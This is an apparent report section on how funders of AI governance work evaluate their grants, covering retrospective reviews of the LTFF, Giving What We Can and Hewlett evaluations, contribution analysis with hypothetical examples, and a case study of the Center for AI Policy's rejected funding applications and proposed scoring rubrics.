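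Whether a deeper review is worth its cost depends mainly on the size of the renewal. Suppose an independent review costs $30,000, and 30% of grantees are so weak that further money would be wasted. For a $1.2 million renewal, the average waste is $360,000, so the review pays for itself if it identifies one in twelve of the weak grantees and doesn't lead the funder to reject good ones. For a $100,000 renewal, it would have to identify all of the weak grantees to break even. Light reviews therefore make much more sense for small grants than for the multimillion-dollar renewals that GovAI has received.

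The rules for renewals partly reflect this, because a much larger request can bring back the extra stage of review. But a strong grantee that wants to expand may then face more review than a weak one that asks for the same amount every two years. The investigator who recommended the first grant may also score the predictions and make the case for the next one. Admitting that the grantee is weak would then mean admitting a mistake and perhaps ending a relationship of several years.

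A light review can lead to a refusal, as it did with the Haitian programme, and the visas that followed suggest that the refusal was wrong. To find out which mistake is more common, a funder could randomly choose a tenth of its large renewals each year and have someone uninvolved in the original grants investigate them in depth. If the investigators nearly always agreed with the shorter reviews, the funder could keep its six-monthly phone calls with more confidence.

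## Retrospective assessments and what they found

In a retrospective assessment, an evaluator looks at finished grants and tries to work out what they achieved. The few public assessments of AI governance funders cover governance grants together with everything else the funder paid for. Some evaluators looked for a grantee's results, while others checked whether the funder had made its decisions carefully.

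### Sempere's review of the LTFF's early grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked for the results of grants from the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after each grant was made. He rated 23 grants and left out five others, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
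| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, and they had received 41% of the money. Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. He found it disappointing at first sight, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk for hits-based giving.

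The true rate could be much higher because there was very little information about six of the grants, which had received over a third of the money. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Sempere relied mainly on brief searches of Google and two online forums, and at first he was inclined to treat a lack of results as failure. When he followed up on some grants, he learned that a few grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

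The ratings also depend on what Sempere thought the fund had expected, and he did not state those expectations for each grant. If the fund gave a project a 20% chance of working and it failed, one reviewer might rate it "not successful", while another might say it went as expected.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated that each view cost about 7 cents and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he could not tell whether the videos had produced researchers or donors or changed society more broadly, which he considered the important question. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so he might have made some of the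 videos without the grant.

The other published assessment was of a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a Moscow community centre for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept it going until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online and ran 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, largely on the organiser's word, and thought the case for the centre's impact was much the same as three years earlier.

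Neither example concerns AI governance, and Sempere kept his other assessments private, so his review gives no public result for governance grants. He withheld the others because a negative review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his judgments might be wrong. The LTFF explained its grants to 21 recipients in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). Readers can look there for governance projects but cannot match them with Sempere's ratings.

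The overall success rate may also not hold for other years. After applications for the April round closed, the fund unexpectedly received about $715,000, so it reopened them for two weeks and then granted $875,150. With so much extra money, it may have accepted projects it would have rejected in another round. Readers of Sempere's review also pointed out that the fund had changed a good deal by 2021.

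Sempere noticed that people who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. This supports the weight funders put on track record, though experienced people may also publish more, which makes their successes easier to find in a quick search. A fund that supported only people with experience would exclude anyone who could not afford to start by working for free.

### The LTFF's own reviews

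Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review. He showed his private assessments to several of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. One manager later said in an online discussion that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluations. The fund had commissioned some such work but was unhappy with the results, and the manager was looking for a better approach.

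The manager did not say who had done the work, which grants it covered or what was wrong with it. The evaluators may have learned too little to justify the cost, or reached conclusions the managers thought were mistaken. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the work.

The manager listed AI governance as an area worth reviewing, but advocacy was unlikely to feature much because the fund had made few advocacy grants and the most notable ones were private. The manager did mention that progress reports on "speculative advocacy" grants had rarely shown success, and was no longer excited about making such grants. This is the closest thing to a public LTFF verdict on advocacy, but it is based on a handful of grants and on grantees' own reports.

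The LTFF does not appear to have published a broader retrospective before its closure in August 2026. When EA Funds announced the successor fund, it called the LTFF "highly impactful" and noted that many organisations had received their first money from it, but cited no evaluation. How much difference that money made depends on how many of these organisations would otherwise have found another funder.

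The new Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports that include an impact assessment, starting before the end of 2026. It has asked donors to judge it by these reports. Early reports should show what the fund supports and how fast it answers applicants, but most policy grants will take much longer to produce results.

Funders could follow many small grants with less work by sending each grantee a form that lists the goals from their application and asks how well they met them. A reviewer could then check a random sample to discourage exaggeration. At one day per grant, checking 5% of the LTFF's 820 grants would have taken about 41 working days. The fund could at least have learned whether grantees with "very little information" online had done anything. Sempere similarly suggested using the reviews that grantees already send to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

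### Giving What We Can's evaluations

In 2023, Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Longview's small public fund. It wanted to know whether donors could rely on the funds to choose grants, so it looked mainly at how they made decisions.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* concluded that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them, and could use more money well. The researchers recommended the fund, partly because they knew of no clearly better way to donate towards reducing catastrophic risks. They also thought the fund should answer applicants faster and keep more and better records of its reasoning. They attributed these problems mostly to a large increase in applications that the fund had struggled to keep up with.

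None of these key findings is about what a grantee achieved. The poor records also make later assessment harder, because if a manager never wrote down why a grant seemed promising, nobody can check whether it succeeded for that reason.

When he evaluated Longview, Townsend had access to internal instructions, grantee questionnaires, a list of advisers, and the files on six grants or investigations. He thought Longview's process was well suited to finding highly cost-effective grants. But he saw only one case in which Longview had investigated a grant thoroughly and then not funded it, so he had little evidence of how well it turned down weak projects.

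He and his colleague had some grantmaking experience but no deep expertise in the subjects that Longview funds. For one technical grant, they looked for missing considerations or bad inferences and found nothing significant. They could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises, but they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the important premises.

Townsend described a grantee's later results for only one grant, the older one whose forecasts he checked. He could not name the grantee, so readers don't know whether it worked on AI.

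Giving What We Can does sometimes withhold its approval. In the same year, it decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations because the method did not sufficiently measure how much good an extra dollar would do. It could inspect GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations, and found only minor problems with their substance. Longview ranked its options informally, with no fixed measure of a grant's benefits and no defined funding bar, so Townsend had less to test. He came to think informal ranking might be reasonable for a funder that makes few grants.

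The recommendation of the two funds was therefore a fairly modest endorsement. Giving What We Can knew of no clearly better option, but it had evaluated only two funders of work on catastrophic risks and had not yet looked at Founders Pledge's fund for the same purpose.

Such an endorsement can also go out of date when staff leave. Giving What We Can has decided it cannot use its evaluation of the LTFF to judge the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. In the EA Funds announcement of the LTFF's closure, a manager who helped close the fund similarly said its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgment.

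### Coefficient Giving's claims of impact

Coefficient Giving makes far larger AI governance grants than either of these funds, but its public account of their results is brief. In his review of 2024, Berger reported that the governance team had launched its first open call. He described the success of only one governance grantee, Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI development. He was proud of its growing recognition, including praise in *The New York Times* for bringing "much-needed rigor and empiricism" to the industry.

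Under Open Philanthropy's own 2018 definitions, favourable press coverage counted as an update, not as impact. An official might have read the article and used Epoch's data to make a better decision, but Berger did not claim this had happened.

He called progress on AI policy in 2024 "disappointing" and pointed to the veto of California's AI bill. The US Senate had also held forums on AI in 2023 and discussed a plan for regulating it, but neither led to meaningful legislation in 2024. Readers can learn from this how the field fared, but not which grantees did well in difficult conditions and which made mistakes.

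Berger gave more detail about housing policy. He wrote that Open New York, a grantee, had "played an important role" in a zoning reform that New York's planning department expects to create 80,000 homes over 15 years. He specified a grantee, an outcome and its expected size, though this doesn't prove that the group made the difference. A sceptical reader could ask city councillors what Open New York did, but there is no comparable claim about AI policy to check.

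The technical safety team had a more concrete result. It had spent about $25 million on tests of what AI systems can do, and Berger reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to measure dangers such as AI systems helping with cyberattacks. If a government relies on a test, an evaluator can ask which other tests were available and whether the results changed any decision.

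In its letter on 2025, Coefficient Giving makes the much broader claim that it "jumpstarted the field" of AI safety and security from 2015 onwards, including work on governance. This is plausible because few other philanthropists took the subject seriously in 2015, so someone else is less likely to have paid for the same work. But the success of ChatGPT and later systems would have drawn researchers and donors to the field anyway. Coefficient Giving's main contribution may have been to start the field several years earlier, so that more people had relevant experience when governments began asking for advice. The letter does not estimate the value of those extra years.

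The letter's main AI example is the training programme MATS, which supplied the figure that over 80% of its alumni work in the field. Berger disclosed that his wife had joined the MATS staff, which is a good reason for someone else to check the figure. Even if confirmed, it would be weak evidence of counterfactual impact, because MATS accepts only 4 to 7% of applicants and many of those it accepts might have entered the field anyway.

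An evaluator could compare the alumni with applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected. In a hypothetical example, if 80% of alumni and 60% of the rejected applicants now worked in the field, the programme would be responsible for about 20 percentage points, or a quarter of the alumni it counts as successes. The programme may also make people better at jobs they would have had anyway.

Berger was more careful about credit for a malaria vaccine whose late-stage trials Coefficient Giving supported. In a footnote to the letter, he wrote that a member of his staff, who had co-invented the vaccine as a student, deserved much more credit than the later funding. He did not divide the credit for AI safety in this way.

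Neither document traces an AI law or a company's safety policy to a particular grant. Annual reviews rarely have room for that much evidence, and this letter was also meant to attract job applicants. But without published grant reviews, the public has little information about the grants' impact beyond these short claims.

### Tracing an outcome back to a grantee

Contribution analysis is one method evaluators have developed for cases like this, where many people influence one outcome and nobody can run an experiment. The evaluator starts with the grantee's theory of change, lists other plausible explanations for the outcome, and looks for evidence that favors one explanation over the others. This usually produces a reasoned judgment about whether the grantee contributed, but not an estimate of how much.

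An evaluation of this kind could help explain why the state committee's amendment shared a 72-hour deadline and two sentences with Larkfield's draft. The evaluator could interview the committee's staff and read its files.

| Possible explanation | What the evaluator would expect to find | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield persuaded the committee to set a deadline | No plan for a deadline before March | A February memo that lists a deadline among the chairman's aims |
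| The committee already wanted a deadline and borrowed Larkfield's text | An earlier plan with the details missing | The same memo, with the number of hours left blank |
| AI companies asked for 72 hours to avoid a stricter limit | Letters or meetings before the vote | Letters from two companies, both sent after the vote |

The memo weakens Larkfield's claim to have persuaded the committee. Suppose the evaluator initially considers the three explanations equally likely. A memo like this would have a 10% chance of existing if Larkfield had persuaded the committee, 60% if the committee had simply borrowed the text, and 30% if companies had asked for the deadline. Because the evaluator began with equal probabilities and these figures add up to 100%, they are also the new probabilities of the three explanations.

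The companies' letters change the picture again. If companies had asked for the deadline, there would be only a 20% chance of finding no letters from before the vote. Under either of the other explanations, the chance would be 80%. The probability that Larkfield persuaded the committee is now

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 13%

The probability that the committee borrowed the text rises to 77%, and the probability that companies were responsible falls to 10%. Larkfield almost certainly contributed, since its sentences are in the amendment. But there is only a 13% chance that the committee would have set no deadline without Larkfield. Larkfield may still have influenced the choice of 72 hours, which could matter if the committee would otherwise have allowed companies a month.

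A funder can learn from this exercise without precise probabilities. The February memo is useful because it fits one explanation much better than another. The shared wording fits at least two explanations, so it can't establish which is correct, even though Larkfield would most like to show it to a funder.

Contribution analysis works best when the evaluator already knows which outcome to investigate. In outcome harvesting, the evaluator first collects changes that people have observed, whether or not the grantee planned them, then works backwards to find their causes. For each change, the evaluator writes down who did something differently, when, and how the grantee may have contributed. Someone independent who knows about the change then confirms or disputes the account.

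In Larkfield's case, the evaluator might find that another state had copied the amendment, an AI company had started publishing accident reports, and several companies had formed a group to oppose reporting rules. A progress report that compared Larkfield's work with its original goals would probably leave out the opposition group, even though it could be Larkfield's most important effect.

This approach suits general support because the funder may not have agreed on detailed goals in advance. But an evaluator who collects changes will miss the occasions when nothing changed. If Larkfield approached twelve committees and one used its draft, the evaluator needs to know about the other eleven. A funder could ask for a full list of the offices Larkfield approached, then use contribution analysis on the few changes that mattered most.

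### The Hewlett Foundation's evaluations

The Hewlett Foundation has paid for evaluations of this kind in other policy areas. RK Evaluation & Strategies' *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* describes a three-person team's evaluation of the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network, which worked on American foreign aid, covering the network's activities and results from 2008 to 2016. The team used contribution analysis to investigate four federal policy outcomes in depth and assessed other results more broadly. The evaluators worked closely with the network, which probably gave them better access but may have made it harder for them to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

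Hewlett's Cyber Initiative is a closer comparison for AI governance. Over ten years, Hewlett spent $163.6 million, including on 344 grants, to build a field of experts who could advise governments on cybersecurity and related issues. The main think tanks it funded included CSET and the Carnegie Endowment, both of which Open Philanthropy also funded.

The Hewlett Foundation commissioned *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016) two years into the programme. The evaluators spent more than 40 hours interviewing over 30 people in confidence, including six from government policymaking. About half of the interviewees were grantees. Nearly half of the grants were less than a year old, and half had not yet produced a written report, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on opinion.

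The evaluators found that a $380,000 grant to Harvard's Berkman Center had led to an influential report, "Don't Panic", at a fairly low cost. The results were less clear for three $15 million grants to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Berkeley, which made up about 70% of the money Hewlett had approved, partly because training new experts takes years. The evaluators thought mid-sized grants had generally done better than larger ones, but a comparison after two years favours projects that produce quick results.

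Former officials told the evaluators that they had almost no time to read outside reports and relied on experts they knew personally. Even "Keys Under Doormats", a highly successful MIT paper, had "barely penetrated into the conservative side" of policymaking, because conservatives thought its authors and the institutions behind it were biased. An evaluator who only counted the paper's readers or citations could have missed this.

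Many interviewees favoured placing technical experts in government. A Stanford graduate student had an 18-month fellowship at the Federal Communications Commission, and his colleagues saw it as one of their programme's most important links to government. Others doubted that a few fellows could have much effect on policy as a whole. Some also worried that fellows would adopt the views of the agencies they joined.

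As the programme ended, Hewlett paid another firm, Informing Change, to assess all ten years. The *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) drew on internal documents, earlier evaluations, survey data and interviews. It concluded that the field was stronger and better connected than at the start. Most grantees thought Hewlett had had a significant impact, and the evaluation found strong evidence for their view.

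The evaluators were less certain about the think tanks. Grantees and experts credited Hewlett's money with creating new ones, whose researchers later testified in Congress or took government jobs. But the evaluators found it hard to determine how much grantees had contributed to policy, because many conversations were informal or confidential. It was also unclear whether the think tanks could raise enough money to survive without Hewlett.

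According to their published list, the evaluators interviewed Hewlett's staff, grantees, consultants who had supported the programme, and other funders. All of them know the work well, but most have some reason to think highly of it. Officials who had received advice from several think tanks would have been better able to say whose advice they had used.

Cyberattacks and digital technology became more important over those ten years, so universities and governments would probably have hired more experts even without Hewlett's grants. One expert described the field's growth as inevitable but thought that Hewlett had made the response faster and more productive. The evaluators reported that enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at the universities Hewlett supported, and that other universities had started their own programmes. The other universities may have been following Hewlett's grantees,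 or all of them may have been responding to the same demand. Comparing universities that received money with similar ones that did not would help to separate these explanations.

In their published conclusion, the evaluators called the field's gains a cause for celebration "regardless of whether they are due to" Hewlett's programme, leaving that question open. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the field, but a funder deciding whether to spend another $163.6 million needs to know how much of the change its money caused.

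Some interviewees also thought that Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other funders, who may have assumed that their money was unnecessary. If a $15 million grant kept away $5 million that others would have given, the field gained only $10 million. Coefficient Giving could have a similar effect in AI governance, and a review of only its grantees' achievements would not show it.

In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation drew a more favourable conclusion, crediting itself with foresight and a "catalytic role" in building the field, though it also published what it thought had fallen short. Another evaluation, *Combatting Digital Disinformation*, was more critical of Hewlett's work on that subject. It credited the foundation with helping a network of scholars and funders to grow, but found uneven progress on the foundation team's own measures. Its evidence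 also did not support the idea that a single field of disinformation research was possible and desirable.

### Where public evidence is missing

None of the four main AI governance funders appears to have published an independent retrospective of its governance grants. Sempere's individual ratings are mostly private, and Townsend described the results of only one grantee, without naming it. Coefficient Giving has published claims about its results but no assessment of what its AI governance grantees caused, and no public retrospective of SFF's grants seems to exist. The funders may have better unpublished evidence.

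Cost is a weak reason not to evaluate the largest grants. Open Philanthropy's two big grants to CSET totaled almost $94 million, so a $200,000 evaluation would cost about 0.2% of that. An evaluator could ask CSET for the ten decisions it believes it influenced most, choose several at random, and interview the officials involved. Many of the officials CSET advised in its first years have probably left their jobs and may be freer to talk, as Nunn was four years after the report on Soviet weapons.

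## The Center for AI Policy: one grantee judged by several funders

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) organisation in Washington that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. It launched in June 2023 and closed about two years later, after most of the large AI safety funders had declined to support it. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for donations and listed CAIP's achievements. Rejected applicants seldom publish what funders told them, but the next month, after the money had run out, Green-Lowe published the rejection emails from Open Philanthropy and Longview in full and quoted several other funders.

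Nearly all the public evidence about this case comes from the rejected applicant, Green-Lowe, or a former member of his staff, and none of the funders appears to have published its own account. Green-Lowe had an interest in showing that the funders had judged badly, and he chose which messages to release. But he sent a draft to five large funders a week before publication, and several people offered corrections, so the quotations are probably accurate.

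### What CAIP could show for two years' work

CAIP's main product was a model bill. It would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to hire private auditors, and allowed a small government office to block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass it soon. He wanted congressional staff to know and trust the bill, so that they would use it when a disaster or a mass movement forced Congress to act.

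This theory of change is reasonable, but it makes CAIP very hard to evaluate. Even if everything had gone well, CAIP would have had no law to point to after two years. A funder had to guess whether CAIP's contacts would last until a crisis and whether anyone would then turn to them.

| What CAIP reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 406 meetings with congressional staff | CAIP could get access, sometimes to senior staff | Whether anyone acted differently afterwards |
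| Eight briefings that reached over 150 staff | Staff would attend events about AI | Whether they took in the warnings about catastrophe, since topics included education and music |
| Edits that three offices accepted in draft bills | The offices found its drafting useful | What they would have written without it; none of the bills passed |
| Endorsements of about a dozen bills | Three sponsors thought CAIP worth quoting in press releases | Whether an endorsement won any votes |
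| Endorsements of two candidates, one of whom later questioned AI companies in language like CAIP's | CAIP may have influenced his letter | Whether he would have sent a similar letter anyway |
| Fifteen proposals for the 2026 defence and spending bills | Several offices had invited proposals | Whether Congress would have adopted any of them |
| 46 mentions in mainstream media | Journalists thought CAIP relevant | Whether the coverage influenced a decision |

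The three edits are the strongest evidence. Green-Lowe described changes such as giving a safety office more power and protecting its officials' financial independence. He would not name the congressional offices because that would breach Washington custom, so the public can't check the claim. A funder could have asked to speak to the offices in confidence. Green-Lowe later told a reader that he would gladly have taken any doubtful donor to CAIP's meetings, and that no donor had raised the problem.

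The failure of the three bills is weak evidence about CAIP's work, because that Congress passed very few bills of any kind. But an edit to a failed bill does good only if legislators later reintroduce the bill or reuse its wording, and CAIP closed before it was clear whether they would.

The meetings are harder to interpret. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. He must have meant a fairly small group of specialists, because Congress has 535 voting members, and even if all 406 meetings had taken place in CAIP's second year, that would be only about 100 a quarter.

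He also estimated that an ordinary congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a single half-hour meeting with CAIP would use up all of it. If CAIP made a poor impression, a better group might have lost its only chance with that aide. The former staff member thought this worry was exaggerated, because an aide who becomes interested in AI will probably make time for more meetings. CAIP's meetings could plausibly have had both effects, using up some aides' time and making others more interested, and a count of meetings can't show which effect was larger.

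CAIP's endorsement of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act shows why counterfactual impact is hard to judge. The bill would have provided $5 million to develop checks on people who order synthetic DNA, and CAIP was the only organisation listed as a supporter. CAIP therefore added support that no other group was giving, but the others may have stayed away because they thought the bill had no chance, in which case the endorsement was useless.

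Green-Lowe also credited CAIP with making press coverage of AI safety groups much friendlier. The former staff member repeated the claim but found a reviewer's alternative explanation fairly convincing. The reviewer suggested that journalists may have turned their attention to AI companies once it became obvious that the companies had more influence in Washington.

When asked, in effect, whether CAIP had made a difference, the former staff member answered that "we don't really know." CAIP may have achieved something, but even someone who had worked there and still wanted donors to support this kind of lobbying could not tell how much, so an outside funder would have struggled too.

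### The funders' replies

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. After several months of correspondence, it thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas and found its lobbying record "better than we initially thought". But it concluded that CAIP's counterfactual impact did not meet an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It explained that money for these groups was scarce, because donations to them are politically sensitive and have fewer tax benefits, and that several good advocacy groups now needed it. Open Philanthropy also had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes".

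This reasoning is better than Green-Lowe acknowledged. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP for developing policy and, to a lesser extent, for educating officials and building public support, but pointed out that an ordinary charity can do all of these. The main reason to spend scarce 501(c)(4) money on CAIP was its lobbying, which Open Philanthropy considered weaker than its other work. CAIP was setting up a partner charity at the time, but delays at the tax authority were holding up a private donor's contribution.

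CAIP could not have done much with the criticism, though. "Political aptitudes" might mean knowing which compromise a committee will accept or knowing the right people. Open Philanthropy gave no example of CAIP getting either wrong, and didn't say how far CAIP fell below the bar. A group that narrowly misses might try to survive another year, while one that misses by a wide margin should probably close.

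One major donor told Green-Lowe that it assessed counterfactual impact by estimating how much good a group's favoured laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He replied that CAIP's laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do far more good. He could be right. Suppose an ambitious group raises the chance of a law worth 100 units from 0.1% to 0.2%, while a cautious group raises the chance of a law worth one unit from 40% to 45%. The ambitious group adds 0.1 units and the cautious one 0.05. But if the ambitious group had raised the chance only to 0.12%, it would have added 0.02 units, less than the cautious group. No funder can detect a difference that small, so the comparison depends on how much the funder trusts the group's political judgment.

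Longview wrote in an email that CAIP was "doing good work" but that its donors couldn't fund all the promising opportunities it had found in AI policy. It said it had completed several other investigations and spoken to its most reliable donors, and it offered to consider CAIP again later. Green-Lowe wondered how Longview could rank CAIP below other groups if it hadn't made numerical predictions about CAIP. Longview may have dropped CAIP in the first stage of its investigation, before its grantmakers make predictions. The email also doesn't show how much of the decision was Longview's own judgment and how much was its donors' preference.

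The Long-Term Future Fund sent CAIP a standard rejection in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. When Green-Lowe approached its managers individually, he got three different answers. One, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought political advocacy was generally unpromising and was not impressed by CAIP's results. This manager offered several times to write up the objections but never did. Another didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong view. A third worried that CAIP was blurring the line between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity, and that it would give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction, but the manager did not respond to them directly.

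The third manager's complaint is the most useful reply because anyone can check it against CAIP's published work. It is also the only one Green-Lowe could rebut with evidence.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which had supported CAIP more than once, let applicants send its recommenders one set of follow-up questions. One recommender had mostly deferred to people in Washington. Another had found more excellent policy groups than there was money to fund. Some thought other groups had done more to bring about "counterfactual policy changes", but did not name the changes. Green-Lowe did not say which grant round these remarks came from. SFF's recommenders can't veto one another, so the remarks don't represent the judgment of the whole panel. Green-Lowe also reported in May 2025 that SFF was about to put limits on its funding for 501(c)(4) groups, which would have hurt CAIP regardless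 of the quality of its work.

Macroscopic Ventures, another funder of AI safety work, wrote only that it had consulted its advisers and decided against a grant.

Other applicants shared CAIP's complaint. Apart Research, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. A senior director at the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, told Green-Lowe that after weeks of negotiation, Open Philanthropy had turned down his communications project without a detailed explanation. Green-Lowe picked these examples himself, but together with his own case they make it fairly clear that experienced applicants could be refused without learning how to improve.

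### What insiders may have known

CAIP's appeal for donations only partly described the organization's problems. Green-Lowe disclosed that the four original team members were volunteers with no political experience, and that much of the team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires. CAIP did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025.

The former staff member was more candid, reporting that several people thought CAIP's biggest mistake was probably hiring too fast, which left employees in jobs that didn't suit them and the team short of technical expertise. A reorganisation fixed only some of this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. One person who left had lost hope that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years, and was not excited about the team.

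The writer at first blamed funders' general dislike of advocacy. People who knew the funders then said that CAIP's own failings had mattered more, and the writer was partly persuaded. None of them thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

Green-Lowe accepted that a co-founder's early exit was a reason for caution, but he believed that funders had treated it as almost decisive. He also believed that the reasons for the exit were mostly private. None of the funders' published replies mentions the departure, so his view of how much it mattered to them is an inference.

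A reader of the appeal drew the opposite lesson from the funders' silence, arguing that when every major funder has turned down a well-known group, there is usually a good reason, which funders have strong incentives not to share. An LTFF manager had argued in an earlier essay, *Select examples of adverse selection*, that publishing a reason for rejection can expose private information, humiliate someone with less power than the funder, or lead other funders to copy a doubtful judgment. The manager gave disguised examples, including an applicant whose earlier grant had produced mediocre results and another whom a different funder considered incompetent for sensitive work.

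The same essay warns against trusting such private information too much. The manager once hesitated over some minor worries about an applicant, then learned that another funder had already paid for the project. None of the worries came true. The manager also noted that most rejected projects have no hidden scandal, and that the funder just thinks they aren't worth their cost.

The refusals are stronger evidence against CAIP if the funders judged it independently. Green-Lowe named eight funders and donors who had declined to fund CAIP. Suppose each would refuse a weak group 90% of the time and, because money is short, a good group 50% of the time. A donor who starts out thinking CAIP is equally likely to be good or weak should be 99% sure it is weak after eight independent refusals. If all eight relied on the same well-connected person, their refusals count as one, and the probability is only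 64%.

The truth is probably in between. According to Green-Lowe, some of the eight had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money, and one SFF recommender admitted deferring to others. If the third parties had worked with CAIP in Congress, their opinion deserved a lot of weight. But neither CAIP nor the other funders could correct a mistake made in a conversation they didn't know about. Commenters on the LTFF manager's essay objected to private warnings in general for this reason, arguing that a funder should either state a serious concern openly or let others make up their own minds.

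### Do grantmakers' backgrounds explain the refusals?

Green-Lowe thought the funders had reached the wrong conclusion because they did not know how to evaluate grants. To support this, he looked up the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF on LinkedIn and their employers' websites. He found one former head of fundraising, three people who had spent a few years at mainstream nonprofits, and two who had briefly held unrelated jobs at such organisations. None seemed to have made grants at a traditional foundation.

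The search could have missed people, and he asked readers for corrections. Even a complete search wouldn't show that traditional experience would have led to better decisions. The Hewlett Foundation had plenty of that experience, and its evaluators still didn't settle how much change its cybersecurity grants had caused. CAIP's case isn't evidence either way, because no experienced foundation officer is known to have assessed it.

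He also claimed that grantmakers favour research because so many of them used to be researchers. He counted about four people with academic backgrounds for every political advocate on the funders' teams, and about three researchers for every advocate among people working on American AI governance. His former colleague put the second ratio closer to five to one. The colleague also estimated, very roughly, that direct lobbying received less than 3% of all AI safety money, though many such grants are private and the true share could be between 1% and 15%.

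These ratios could reflect a preference among grantmakers for people like themselves, but they could also have other causes. Tax law makes lobbying harder to fund, and a bad campaign can do more damage than a bad paper. There may also be too few skilled advocates. The former staff member knew of more than ten fellowships for AI safety researchers and none that led directly into advocacy.

Two facts count against the theory that grantmakers' backgrounds explain CAIP's loss of funding. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that lobbies in Washington, so its staff were willing to fund lobbyists. And according to Green-Lowe, CAIP's income fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025. Grantmakers' backgrounds changed little in that time, and any change was in CAIP's favour, because funders were starting to hire people with political experience.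 Their backgrounds may still help explain why advocacy gets so little money overall.

### The case for scoring rubrics

Green-Lowe's argument about feedback is stronger. Even careful grantmakers can't improve with practice unless they learn which of their grants worked, and in AI governance they may find out only when it is too late to change anything. When a reader objected that progress in advocacy can be measured in detail, Green-Lowe agreed but thought it took deliberate effort. He suggested counting meetings with politicians, favourable media mentions, endorsements that congressional offices quote, and edits to bills, weighted by importance.

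CAIP's own uncertainty about its impact supports this premise. So do Open Philanthropy's forecasts, which were only modestly better than guesses.

He proposed to fix this with a written rubric that awards points for specific achievements. He had worked for five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A programme that moved people into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them earn more. Independent judges scored what could not be counted, and HomeBase published the totals. Applicants knew in advance what the judges wanted and could usually work out whether they would keep their funding.

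Green-Lowe wanted grantmakers to be able to overrule the points total if they wrote down why. He thought having to explain an exception would expose favouritism they might not notice in themselves.

However, the homelessness rubric works because housing a homeless person is a good outcome in itself, while a meeting with a congressional aide is good only if it leads to something else. If grantmakers get too little feedback to learn what leads to safer AI, the people who write the rubric won't know how many points to give a meeting either.

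In a hypothetical comparison of two rival institutes, Larkfield held 200 meetings and got edits into three bills that failed, while Marlow held 20 meetings and got one edit into a law. A judge scores each institute on both activity and results.

| | Activity (out of 10) | Results (out of 10) | Total if activity counts for 60% | Total if results count for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
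| Marlow | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

The weights determine the winner, though Green-Lowe would answer that written weights can at least be criticized. He made this point about Ability Central, a foundation whose rubric gives five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project is necessary. He thought this weighting was wrong, but he could object to it only because the foundation had published it. This is a good argument for writing weights down, but a funder that treats the total score as a measurement will still mislead itself.

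### The cost of a rubric

Green-Lowe estimated that Open Philanthropy could afford to spend at least $600,000 a year designing and explaining rubrics for AI governance. He assumed that it gives over $100 million a year in AI governance grants and that a foundation spends 11 to 15% on administration, then allotted 5% of the administrative budget to this work. For $100 million in grants, that gives $550,000 to $750,000, which roughly matches his estimate. The $100 million figure is less certain because there is no published total to check it against. If the real figure were $50 million, the budget would be $275,000 to $375,000, still enough to pay at least one full-time employee.

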